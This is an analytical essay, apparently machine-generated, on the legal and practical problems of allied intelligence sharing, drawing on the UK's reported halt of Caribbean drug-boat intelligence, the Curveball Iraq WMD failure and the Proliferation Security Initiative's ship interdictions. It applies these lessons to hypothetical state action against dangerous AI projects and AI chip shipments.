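CNN reported on 11 November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Britain has intelligence assets in several Caribbean territories and had helped track such boats for years. It usually sent the information to a multinational task force in Florida, according to Firstpost, and the US Coast Guard then boarded the boats, detained the crews and seized the drugs. In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats and killing the people on board. British officials considered this unlawful, and the suspension began more than a month before CNN reported it.

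The British information was the same as before. But a boat's position that would once have led to an arrest could now lead to several deaths, and Britain did not want to share responsibility for them.

Neither government confirmed the story. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "false" without saying what was wrong with it. A British spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the government did not comment on intelligence matters and that the United States was its closest ally (*UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). Downing Street did not deny the report, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, asked Gabbard to tell the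 committee whether it was accurate. In July 2026, The Contrarian wrote only that Britain "may have" stopped or limited this sharing. The evidence for the suspension is therefore a credible press report, not an announced policy. By contrast, Colombia's President Gustavo Petro openly ordered his security forces to suspend their dealings with American agencies for as long as the strikes continued.

Britain was worried about what lawyers call complicity. The main rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission drafted and the International Court of Justice accepts as customary law. Just Security explains that a state is responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and is bound by the same rule. Intelligence can count as help. Knowing a boat's location helps a state destroy it, the prohibition on arbitrary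 killing binds every state, and after some twenty strikes no government could say it hadn't known. Under human rights law, consciously taking the risk of helping with a wrongful act may be enough, but this is unsettled.

All of this depends on the strikes being unlawful. The US government says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the dead were unlawful combatants. Just Security argues that drug trafficking is not armed violence and that the targeted gangs do not appear to have organised armed forces. If the American position were right, and the strikes broke no other rule, Britain would not have been assisting a wrongful act.

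### When a warning could lead to a strike

Suppose British intelligence finds a foreign laboratory it considers dangerous. Whether the law lets Britain tell the United States depends mostly on what the Americans are likely to do. If they will ask the host country's police to search the building, or ask a port to hold the next shipment of chips under local law, Britain is not assisting a wrongful act by telling them.

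A bombing is much harder to justify, and in one respect the law is stricter than it was for the boats. Just Security argues that the UN Charter's ban on force did not cover the boat strikes, because it protects states and the boats were stateless. A laboratory stands on a state's territory, so without that state's consent or the UN Security Council's approval, the attacker would have to claim self-defence. That normally requires an armed attack that has happened or is imminent, and an unfinished training run is hard to describe as either. Those who fear advanced AI most would answer that nobody could stop such a system once it attacked, so the only effective defence comes early. A partner that accepts this argument can share the laboratory's location, but one that rejects it and expects a strike would, by sharing, be helping with an attack it believes is illegal.

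Sabotaging a training run with malicious software might injure nobody, in which case the rule against arbitrary killing would not apply. It could still violate the host state's sovereignty, and a partner that supplied the network details would have contributed to the violation. Governments disagree about how far international law restricts such cyber operations, so their lawyers might well reach different conclusions about the same request for intelligence.

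The knowledge requirement makes the first case easier than later ones. If no state had ever bombed an AI laboratory, Britain could honestly say that it had expected a police search. After one bombing, that would be less believable. Public threats have a similar effect. A government that promises to destroy rogue data centres may deter a few sponsors, but it also tells its allies how it might use their warnings. They may then stop helping it find the data centres.

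### Attaching conditions

A government can try to keep sharing intelligence but limit its use. According to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025), Canada intended to keep working with the US Coast Guard on drug boats but made clear that it did not want its intelligence used to target them for lethal strikes. An equivalent condition for AI would let the recipient use the intelligence to stop a shipment or request a search, but not to attack the site. Such a condition is attractive because a complete suspension also prevents the lawful seizures that everyone wanted.

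Just Security doubts that even diplomatic assurances would reduce the legal risk enough, because a supplier can't plausibly claim ignorance of what such information makes possible. Such assurances would also be hard to enforce. Suppose Canada tells the United States about the smelter on condition that nobody attacks it. An American satellite then photographs the building, and a month later the United States bombs it. American officials could say they relied on the photographs. Canada would suspect that they had used its tip to aim the satellite, but it couldn't prove this without seeing their targeting records, which they would be very reluctant to show.

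Some arrangements would make a condition easier to enforce. The supplier could require its written consent before anyone used its material to plan an attack, and could station an officer at the recipient's centre to inspect the record of who had read it. It could also send only a container number and an arrival date, which wouldn't reveal where the smelter is. The recipient might let the container through and follow it, but that would take time and might fail. If the country with the port could be trusted, it would be safer still to warn its customs service directly without telling the bombers' government, though the supplier would lose any help that government could have given.

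Otherwise the supplier's main sanction is to stop sharing. That threat has some force when the recipient needs a steady supply of intelligence, as it does with drug boats, because new ones keep sailing. It has much less force when the target is a single AI laboratory, and it is weakest in the emergencies where a strike is most likely. A president who believed that the laboratory was about to cause a catastrophe would probably destroy it even if that meant losing future Canadian tips.

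A law in the recipient's country can also make it harder for its intelligence service to keep a promise to another service. The Contrarian described an American intelligence funding bill for 2027 that would require sharing intelligence with Israel. It predicted that Congress would pass the bill, and reported that European governments wanted their own information kept separate so that the Israeli military couldn't use it to choose targets.

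### Transatlantic sharing in 2026

In July 2026 the United States and Europe were still exchanging intelligence on serious threats. Tapio Vaskio, co-founder of a defence advisory firm, wrote in The Contrarian that the CIA had recently been warning European allies about possible limited Russian attacks on NATO countries. He also thought that trust had declined, citing the dismissal of many experienced American officers, including the director and deputy director of the NSA, and Washington's temporary withdrawal of advanced AI models from foreign users. His is one commentator's view, but the Dutch service heads had also called overall relations with the Americans excellent even as they shared less, according to Odessa Journal's *Dutch intelligence is reducing its data sharing with U.S. intelligence agencies*.

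Vaskio draws too sharp a contrast between this and the Iraq war and the war on terror, when, he says, sharing continued despite political disputes. Just Security reports that Germany and other European states froze some intelligence after learning of torture by the United States, and that France cut back over the invasion of Iraq. Allies have long suspended some of their sharing, usually while continuing most of it. However, the Dutch heads said that, for the first time, political developments inside the United States were directly shaping their services' ties with it.

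European services have meanwhile moved closer together. Akerboom said that a group including the Dutch, British, German, French, Polish and Scandinavian services now exchanges more information, including raw data. Russia's war in Ukraine prompted this, and he gave no indication that the group works on AI projects. Sharing with the European Union's analysis centres remains voluntary, according to a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, although the Dutch government favours closer cooperation. An editorial in Militaire Spectator (2026), a Dutch military journal, went further and said that an independent intelligence position is necessary for effective defence when a leading ally publicly plays down facts.

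Doing without American intelligence would be expensive for Europe. In the December debate, a Dutch member of parliament who wanted stronger European cooperation noted that the Americans had warned Germany of attacks in the past, and said that doing such work without them would take more money or wider powers. Vaskio also considers American capabilities far superior to Europe's. The northern European services could pool customs, company and bank records on a suspected AI project, but they would probably still need American satellites and intercepts to find a hidden site outside Europe.

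## Iraq's mobile laboratories and the cost of sharing a claim without its source

An ally can share a great deal of intelligence but withhold what the recipient most needs, such as access to the source. Before the 2003 Iraq war, Germany told the United States what an Iraqi informant had said about mobile biological weapons laboratories, but refused to let American officers question him. American agencies wrote almost 100 reports based on his account and, relying on them, confidently judged that Iraq had the laboratories. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories.

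Two official inquiries explain how this happened. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, covered Iraq in the *Case Study* chapter of its 2005 report. In Britain, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004) compared what the government had believed with the secret reports on which those beliefs were based.

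### An informant only Germany could question

The informant, code-named Curveball, was a chemical engineer seeking asylum. The published American report doesn't name the country that held him, but the journalists Drogin and Goetz identified that country's intelligence service as Germany's Federal Intelligence Service, the BND. From early 2000 the BND passed the results of its interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the invasion, Curveball claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units to evade UN inspectors and that three had begun producing biological agents.

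The Germans said that Curveball would refuse to speak to Americans, and several times they said that he spoke no English. One American met him in May 2000, to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a bad hangover. By early 2001 the BND was describing him as "out of control" and couldn't find him.

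Defense HUMINT did not try to check his story. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging credibility was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically possible, and it was. American contractors replicated the design he described and found that it worked, which showed that someone could build such a laboratory but not that Iraq had built one.

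In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. This should have worried American analysts more, but they set it aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

Britain received the same story and couldn't question Curveball either. Butler and colleagues don't name him, but their description clearly fits him. When British officers interviewed him after the war, they learned that the reports contained an important technical error. The laboratories he described would have made a slurry, which doesn't keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. According to the review, if Britain had had direct access to him from 2000, it would have lacked its main evidence that Iraq held recently produced stocks. A recipient that can't question the source can therefore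 be misled by a mistake in the reporting as well as by a lie.

### The reports that seemed to confirm him

In a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier assessments they had said only that it could have them. They attributed their finding on mobile facilities to multiple sources, but the WMD Commission found that some of these sources had contributed far more than others.

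| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA declared them fabricated and withdrew them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003; nobody withdrew or corrected it |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | One, in early 2002 | Defense HUMINT issued a warning in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but analysts used the report again from July |
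| A fourth source | One, on fermentation units mounted on trucks and railway cars | Analysts cited it in support of Curveball |

These other men were separate people, so their reports could have been corroboration if they had been reliable. But the reports fitted the analysts' theory, and the analysts were slow to question them. The warning about the exile group's man wasn't attached to his original report, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his.

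Curveball's reports also made the evidence look broader than it was. The WMD Commission observed that frequent reports on one subject seem to confirm each other even when they share a source. Analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one person. Allied opinion could mislead them in a similar way. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 cited a 2001 meeting at which every participating service had judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable. Agreement among services that rely on the same German interviews is weaker evidence than several independent opinions would be, because they can all make the same mistake.

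Curveball's reports about biological weapons also affected judgments about Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme. After the reports arrived, they reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

In September 2002 a new informant told the British, through an established source, about mobile fermentation equipment made for the Iraqi military, supposedly to produce protein for food or animal feed. Butler and colleagues report that the informant was suspicious of the equipment's purpose but didn't connect it with biological warfare. The government nonetheless stated in its public dossier that recent intelligence "confirms that the Iraqi military have developed mobile facilities."

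### How the claim reached the Security Council

In the autumn of 2002, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service had lunch with one of its representatives and asked to interview Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative called this a waste of time and said that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would officially deny these doubts if asked, to avoid embarrassment.

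The division chief told the WMD Commission that he had passed this on, though he hadn't thought it very important at the time. He assumed other evidence supported the claim. Because he didn't know how much depended on Curveball, he couldn't tell how much his warning mattered.

On 19 December CIA officers met to settle the question. A subordinate of the division chief argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that his reports had become less useful once he had secured the right to stay in Germany. The agency's specialist on Iraqi biological weapons defended him because his account was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The specialist prevailed, and a summary written on 20 December played down the doubts. The same day the Germans again refused access to him, but they allowed the Americans to use the information publicly if they protected the source.

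On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it. Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech to the UN Security Council, but on 5 February he presented the mobile laboratories as fact. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, notes that both major official US investigations traced the claim mainly to Curveball.

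The WMD Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told Powell of the doubts, and nobody told him that another of his sources was a known fabricator. The division chief said he had warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and the director, George Tenet, but McLaughlin didn't remember a warning and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq during the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed there in 1998. When the agency finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall that blocked the route he had described for the mobile laboratories. CIA officers concluded he had invented the story, probably to gain asylum.

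Some disagreement remains about what the Germans told the Americans. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz they had warned that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with his story about the 1998 accident, which he placed at the site of a production run. The officials had an obvious reason to blame Washington, but they may still be right. Transcripts of the original interviews would help settle the matter. The CIA asked for them less than two weeks before Powell spoke, and three days later its officers were still trying to get them.

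### Counting one source twice

A recipient who doesn't know a report's source can't judge how reliable the report is or tell whether the next one is new evidence. Simple arithmetic shows how much the second problem matters.

Suppose allied services are watching 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 100 are weapons laboratories. Each site has a 10% chance of being a laboratory before any report arrives. Suppose an informant would report half of the laboratories and, by mistake, a tenth of the innocent sites. A report is then five times as likely for a laboratory as for an innocent site. The informant would report 50 laboratories and 90 innocent sites, so a reported site has a 50 in 140 chance of being a laboratory, or about 36%.

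Suppose a second report names the same site. If it comes from another informant who is equally accurate and learned of the site independently, he would report half of the 50 laboratories and a tenth of the 90 innocent sites. That leaves 25 laboratories and 9 innocent sites, so the probability that the site is a laboratory is about 74%. A third independent report would raise it to 93%.

But if the second report comes from the same informant through a different ally, the probability stays near 36%, because he would repeat all 140 of his claims, whether correct or mistaken. It might change a little if he added details that someone could check.

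Often the recipient won't know whether both reports come from one person. The table shows the right answer for different probabilities that they do, assuming a shared source is equally likely for laboratories and innocent sites.

| Chance that both reports share a source | Probability that the site is a laboratory |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 36% |

Even a small chance that both reports come from the same source lowers the figure considerably. Two independent informants would both be wrong about only 1% of innocent sites, but if both reports come from one informant, both can be wrong about 10% of them. An analyst who thinks there is an even chance of a shared source should therefore give an estimate much closer to 36% than to 74%.

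All of this assumes that a report is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a judgement about the informant. An informant who would tell the same story either way provides no evidence, so the probability should stay at 10% however often he repeats it.

### Why AI projects invite false alarms

Suppose an engineer tells Dutch intelligence that his former employer is secretly training an AI system to attack power grids. The Dutch remove the details that could identify him and send the report to Britain and Canada. Britain includes the claim in its own assessment and, with Dutch consent, sends that to Canada too. Canadian analysts now have a Dutch report and a British one. The two are worded differently, and the edits that protect the engineer also removed the details that would show he is the source of both.

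The Canadians look for confirmation and find that the company has bought 8,000 chips, has hired security researchers and uses a lot of electricity. All of this fits the engineer's story, but it would also be true of a company training an ordinary model to find faults in software. The CIA officer who distrusted Curveball similarly argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to a particular place, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

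Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes led to the same kind of error. Most US agencies decided the tubes were for enriching uranium, partly because they could serve that purpose. But the tubes matched those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. AI chips have even more innocent uses than the tubes did, and computer code may not show what a project is for either. Engineers can use much of the same training software for a weather model and a hacking tool, and defenders write attack code to test their own systems.

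The starting probability may also be much lower for AI projects than the 10% in the example. If only one suspicious data centre in 100 housed a dangerous project, a single report of the same quality would raise the probability to about 5%, and two independent reports would raise it to only about 20%. Governments could still have good reason to investigate, but most of the companies they investigated would be innocent.

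Closer surveillance can mislead analysts. The WMD Commission found that the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but analysts did not realise how much it had grown. They saw more lorries at ammunition depots and inferred more activity, but much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. An ally that started photographing a data centre every day would also see more deliveries, even if the number of deliveries had not changed.

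A search that finds nothing should also lower the probability. A CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless UN searches showed how well Iraq had hidden its laboratories. Suppose a search would find 60% of real laboratories. Searches of the 140 sites our informant reported would then find nothing at 20 laboratories and 90 innocent sites, so finding nothing at a site would lower the probability that it held a laboratory from 36% to 18%. Finding nothing might count for less in a search for an AI project, since a company can delete or move its code before inspectors arrive. But there is little point in searching if no result could ever count in the company's favour.

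### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give every source a permanent number and put it on each report based on what they said. In the example, the Canadians would have seen the engineer's number on both the Dutch and the British reports. Anyone who passed information to a source would also need a number. Butler and colleagues found that some of Britain's Iraqi sources were passing on what others had told them, so two sources with different numbers could be repeating the same person's story.

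The agency that owns the source would be less able to protect him. Anyone with all the reports under one number could compare what the person knew and when, and perhaps infer where he worked, which might identify him if the AI project had only 40 senior staff. A safer version would let recipients ask the agency whether two reports share a source and get only a yes or no. The answer would still reveal something, and the agency would have to give it promptly and honestly.

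Joint questioning would give allies a better basis for judging the source. An outsider might ask an informant on an AI project where the servers were, who approved the training run and which days he was at work. Answers to such questions are more useful for judging him than technical fluency. Curveball had that fluency, and the CIA learned a good deal by asking him about the wall.

The owner has serious reasons to refuse. CIA officers warned that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if anyone exposed him. An informant may also stop talking when a foreigner is present, or start working for the foreigner's service instead. The owner could instead share full transcripts or ask the informant the ally's questions. These options expose the informant less, but the ally can't follow up on an evasive answer.

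Even direct access to a source doesn't guarantee that allies will agree. After questioning Curveball, the CIA rejected all his reports, while British intelligence told Butler and colleagues that it was still too early to do so. Recipients also have to examine what they receive. In October 2002 the CIA received documents that supposedly showed an Iraqi agreement to buy uranium from Niger, but it didn't examine them properly for months. UN nuclear inspectors quickly recognised them as forgeries. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

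Recording dissent means writing down doubts about a report, with the reasons, and sending them to everyone who receives the report. The German representative's remarks at lunch would then have reached Powell along with the claim. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA's criticisms of Curveball became less pointed in writing and as they moved up the hierarchy, so summaries should quote doubts in their original wording.

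This would embarrass the agency that owns the source. The BND would have had to admit in writing that it doubted reports it officially supported, and its partners might have trusted its other reports less. Individual officers can also suffer for raising doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reported that CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit it had been duped were forced out of their jobs. An agency that wants its officers to record doubts has to protect those who do.

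Secrecy can also keep a report from the people most likely to object to it. In September 2002 British intelligence received a sensitive report that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents, but did not show it to the specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff best able to assess it. It withdrew the report in July 2003, after the war. Butler and colleagues accepted the need to protect the source but thought the experts should have seen the report. For AI, that would mean letting a few engineers see the sensitive reports.

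Some reforms had begun by 2005. The CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources in September 2004, and Defense HUMINT started attaching warnings to reports from known fabricators when it reissued them. The CIA's director was also working on procedures for linking reports to later corrections across the agencies. But the WMD Commission noted that the agencies still could not electronically trace which sources lay behind a finished assessment. In Britain, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the government's report on carrying out the Butler conclusions, records that the government accepted them in full.

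These steps were too recent for the commission to judge whether they worked. They also did little to solve the problem Curveball posed. American agencies can number and trace their own sources, but they still depend on what an ally is willing to tell them about its sources.

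## The Proliferation Security Initiative and the interception of ships

A claim about cargo is easier to check than Curveball's story was, because anyone with the right to open the container can look inside. Governments often lack that right, or get it after the ship has left. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in Krakow on 31 May 2003, is an attempt to prepare for such searches. Its members want to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that could carry them, and the materials for making either. They deal with the last step in the smelter example, when a customs officer in C has to decide whether to open a crate.

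### What the endorsing states undertake

The initiative has no treaty, staff, headquarters or budget, and its participants call it "an activity, not an organization". An informal group of 21 states plans its exercises, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. A government joins by endorsing the Proliferation Security Initiative's non-binding *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (online version, 2018), which the eleven founding states issued in September 2003.

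States that endorse the initiative commit to adopt "streamlined procedures for rapid exchange" of information about suspected shipments and to protect one another's classified material. They don't promise to hand over any particular report, whereas the Five Eyes agencies promise to share intercepts. Their commitments on searches depend on where the cargo is.

| Situation | What an endorsing state undertakes |
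|---|---|
| Its own ship, in its own waters or on the high seas | To board and search on its own initiative, or when another state asks and shows "good cause" |
| Its own ship, which another state wants to board | To "seriously consider" consenting |
| A foreign ship in its waters or ports | To stop and search it on reasonable suspicion; it may make a search the condition of entry |
| An aircraft crossing its territory | To make it land for inspection, or refuse it passage beforehand |
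| Cargo changing ships or planes at its ports or airfields | To inspect it and seize what is forbidden |

These undertakings apply only as far as national and international law already permit. Members can also decline any request. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Joseph, 2004) points out that France could refuse if the United States asked it to help stop a ship.

A ship on the high seas is generally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, so other states normally need that country's permission to board. Panama and Liberia register more foreign vessels than anyone else, so an American officer worried about a cargo might need an answer from Panama City at any hour. The United States has negotiated agreements in advance to speed this up, and had eight by October 2007 (Boese, 2008, *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*). Four of them let the Americans board if the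 flag state hasn't replied within two or four hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2007). That is much faster than the seven working days that American guidance allows for answering a request to share intelligence. It is less clear whether anyone has used the agreements. *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*, in Arms Control Today, reports that in 2006 an American official refused to say whether they had been used.

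The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) contains 116 states, and participants in a Tokyo exercise gave the same number in December 2025, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*. Singapore, Malaysia, Panama and the United Arab Emirates, which all lie on important shipping routes, have endorsed the initiative's principles. China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, South Africa and Russia are not on the list. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is also absent.

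Members still use the initiative. On 2 October 2026 the United States and other participants promised to share intelligence more closely and act faster to stop weapons-related transfers to and from Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*.

### The So San

In December 2002, before the initiative existed, American intelligence detected a merchant ship, the *So San*, that had left a North Korean harbour. According to Joseph, it was heading for an unidentified destination in the Middle East. The United States asked Spain to have its navy stop and inspect the ship. On 9 December, after the ship tried to evade them, Spanish special forces boarded it by rope from helicopters and found 15 Scud B missiles, 15 warheads and missile fuel oxidiser.

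The *So San* was flying no flag. International law lets a navy stop such a ship in international waters, so Spain apparently did not need anyone's consent to board. But that power covered only the search. Two days later Yemen announced that the missiles were its own, bought from North Korea under a 1999 contract. No treaty prohibited the sale. Vice President Dick Cheney called Yemen's president, who repeated a promise to buy no more missiles from North Korea, and the Americans let the ship go. It reached Yemen on 14 December.

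Sceptics thought the United States released the missiles because it needed Yemen's help in preparing for war with Iraq, and used the law as an excuse. The legal and political reasons may both have played a part. Whatever the reason, Yemen received the missiles even though the tip was accurate, an ally acted on it, and the search found the weapons.

The episode embarrassed the Bush administration and helped bring about the initiative. Yet Joseph argues that the initiative would not have changed the outcome, because its members use only the legal powers they already have. Similarly, a port might stop the right container of AI chips but have to release it because the buyer has a valid contract.

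### The BBC China

The *BBC China* carried parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The parts came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who was selling the technology to Libya. Western agencies had followed Khan for years and had informants inside his network, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023). The agencies had put off closing the network down to learn how far it reached.

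1. In August 2003 a Malaysian factory shipped five containers of parts. The CIA had penetrated the factory, and satellites followed the cargo to Dubai, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a press account. There someone relabelled it "used machinery" and transferred it to the German-owned *BBC China*.
2. In late September, American and British intelligence established that the ship was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* reported that the German government and the shipping company then helped the Americans to divert it.
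3. The ship had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya when it changed course. It reached the Italian port of Taranto on 4 October.
4. American and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, by one account that RUSI cites. American military trucks took five containers to a guarded warehouse. The ship's manifest didn't mention the parts.

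Each participant needed much less information than the agencies had. According to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, the shipowner learned of intelligence that his vessel might be carrying centrifuge parts. The captain needed only a list of numbers, and neither man had to know that the CIA was inside the factory. A tip alone was enough here because Germany and Italy trusted the sender and the cargo was easy to recognise.

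With the owner's cooperation, the ship sailed to an Italian port, so nobody had to board it at sea. Italy could search it there as it could any other ship in its harbour. RUSI describes the vessel as German-flagged, in which case Germany could also have authorised a search on the high seas. Both governments would have had these long-standing powers without the initiative.

The seizure gave the United States and Britain physical evidence with which they could confront Libya without revealing how they had found it. An ally could also examine a centrifuge component for itself, which nobody could do with Curveball's laboratories. The best argument for interdiction as a form of intelligence sharing is probably that a successful search gives allies physical evidence, so they don't have to rely on a secret claim.

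The seizure was still only a partial success. The containers held the fourth consignment from the Malaysian factory. Another shipment of centrifuge components escaped the same authorities and reached Libya in March 2004, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency report quoted by Business Recorder (2004). Libya itself disclosed that shipment.

### Whose success was it?

American officials soon credited the initiative with the seizure, as Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, did in February 2004. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who championed the initiative, said the seizure played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision to give up its weapons.

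Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, reported that some officials disputed crediting the seizure to the initiative. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, told him the operation was "separate" from the initiative and came out of earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was "carried out in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". Other accounts from officials of participating governments agree. On 27 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, still called the seizure a success of the initiative. Four days later she said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action".

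Another assistant secretary, Stephen Rademaker, thought the question pointless. He argued that the initiative exists to make such operations easier, so any success by its members counts as a success for it. He had a point, because operations are hard to classify when a group has no staff or ships of its own. But if every seizure by a member counts, the number of seizures can't show whether the initiative made a difference. Wolf's account fits the dates better, since the agencies had been following Khan for years and the founders had issued their principles only a month before the interception.

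Bolton's claim about Libya also needs qualifying. According to SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological*, Libya's intelligence chief had reportedly approached British intelligence in March 2003, about seven months before the seizure, and offered to give up the weapons. The seizure may still have made it harder for Libya to hide things in the negotiations.

### Secrecy, law and results

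The claimed total of successful interceptions rose from 11 in 2005 to more than 30 in 2006, and by 2008 two former officials wrote of "dozens". Outsiders had no way to check these figures. At a briefing reported by Boese, American officials said that even they didn't know the full total, because participants keep some operations secret from each other. One official at the briefing defined a success as any time "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination".

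The Arms Control Association compared the 30 interceptions over three years with a Stanford database that recorded an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year, and called the result rather poor. The comparison is loose because the initiative also covers missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and because nobody knows how many shipments went unnoticed. Supporters reply that publishing details would expose sources and teach smugglers what to avoid, and they prefer to judge the initiative by its training. By mid-2008, more than 70 countries had taken part in 35 exercises. Exercises improve cooperation, but a port whose staff have trained well may still receive no useful tips.

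In 2008 Washington described five cases to participants:

- A European government refused an export licence for coolers that Iran could have used in its heavy-water reactor programme.
- A third country stopped steel plates on their way to Iran and returned them.
- Port authorities seized American equipment for testing missile components, bound for Syria.
- An Asian government sent back a rocket-fuel ingredient intended for Iran.
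- A country denied a Syrian plane passage to North Korea.

Customs officers, licensing officials and air traffic authorities did most of this work, and no boarding at sea appears in any of the descriptions. In at least two cases, the coolers and the plane, the other government acted on American information. The goods or their recipients mostly fell under national export controls or UN Security Council resolutions, which gave officials a reason to act. Boese concluded that nobody could know whether those states would have cooperated without the initiative.

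Critics have also accused the initiative of stretching international law. China said it stayed out because participants had not completely ruled out interceptions that current law does not allow, as quoted in TerraDaily's *China Wont Sign On To PSI*. Bolton had encouraged this fear by suggesting that self-defence could justify action in international waters. Joseph replies that other members never endorsed the suggestion, that Bolton stopped repeating it, and that every official statement commits participants to existing law. That is a good answer to the charge that the initiative itself is illegal, but keeping to existing law also means that a sponsor can often avoid interception by using its own ships or those of a country that won't consent.

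The United States tried to close this gap in 2004 by seeking a Security Council resolution that would authorise interdiction, but it dropped the provision when China threatened a veto. In 2005, amendments to a maritime convention made it an offence to transport weapons of mass destruction and related equipment, but the amendments still require the flag state's consent before a ship is boarded.

A mistaken search can also be expensive. In 1993 American intelligence suspected a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The suspicion was wrong, and the Arms Control Association cites the ship's detention as an unjustified interdiction. The initiative's early participants discussed whether shipowners should receive compensation in such cases. The association proposed a neutral body to assess the intelligence and decide what counts as good cause. Such a body might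 reassure countries that distrust American intelligence, but the supplying agencies would have to show it their evidence, and its decisions would take time.

Some countries object that the members choose their targets politically. Bolton said openly that the members were worried about "rogue states" and terrorists rather than every country with weapons outside the treaties, such as Israel, India and Pakistan. Joseph thinks a voluntary group may reasonably concentrate on what threatens it most. Such selectivity would be harder to defend with AI, because the intercepting countries may themselves be running the largest AI projects.

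### When the cargo is AI chips

*The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute Press, 2009), by former American officials who had worked on the initiative, considers whether it could be a model for cooperation in other fields. AI chips look like a promising case, since imported chips must cross a border and smugglers already move them through Southeast Asia. But the initiative's principles cover only weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and "related materials". Members could try to stretch that last phrase to include chips for a weapons programme, though it would hardly cover a project that governments feared because its developers might lose control of the AI system.

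Changing the text would be easier than deciding which chips to stop. Even with weapons, the Arms Control Association considered goods with both civilian and military uses perhaps the greatest obstacle to the initiative. An American official told the 2008 briefing that "the end user is paramount" in deciding which trade to block. For chips, that decision depends almost entirely on the end user. The *BBC China*'s containers held parts that supported the suspicion as soon as someone opened them. If C's customs officer opens a crate bound for the smelter, he will find the same servers he would find in a crate bound for a hospital or a bank.

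The search can still reveal deception. The crate may hold servers when the papers list air conditioners, or the named buyer's address may be an empty office. Serial numbers may lead back to a customer who had promised not to resell. False papers would also give the officer a lawful reason to act without proving what the chips were for. In August 2003, Taiwanese officials similarly used a minor customs offence to search a ship from North Korea in harbour, and they confiscated 158 barrels of a chemical that can be used to make weapons. Joseph compares this approach to stopping a suspect's car for a broken tail light.

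If the shipping papers are accurate, the officer may have no legal ground for keeping the chips. An American export rule does not automatically bind a port in another country, and most chip shipments would not fall under a Security Council resolution like those on Iran and North Korea. The officer might have to release the cargo, as happened with the *So San*, and the buyer may have done nothing illegal.

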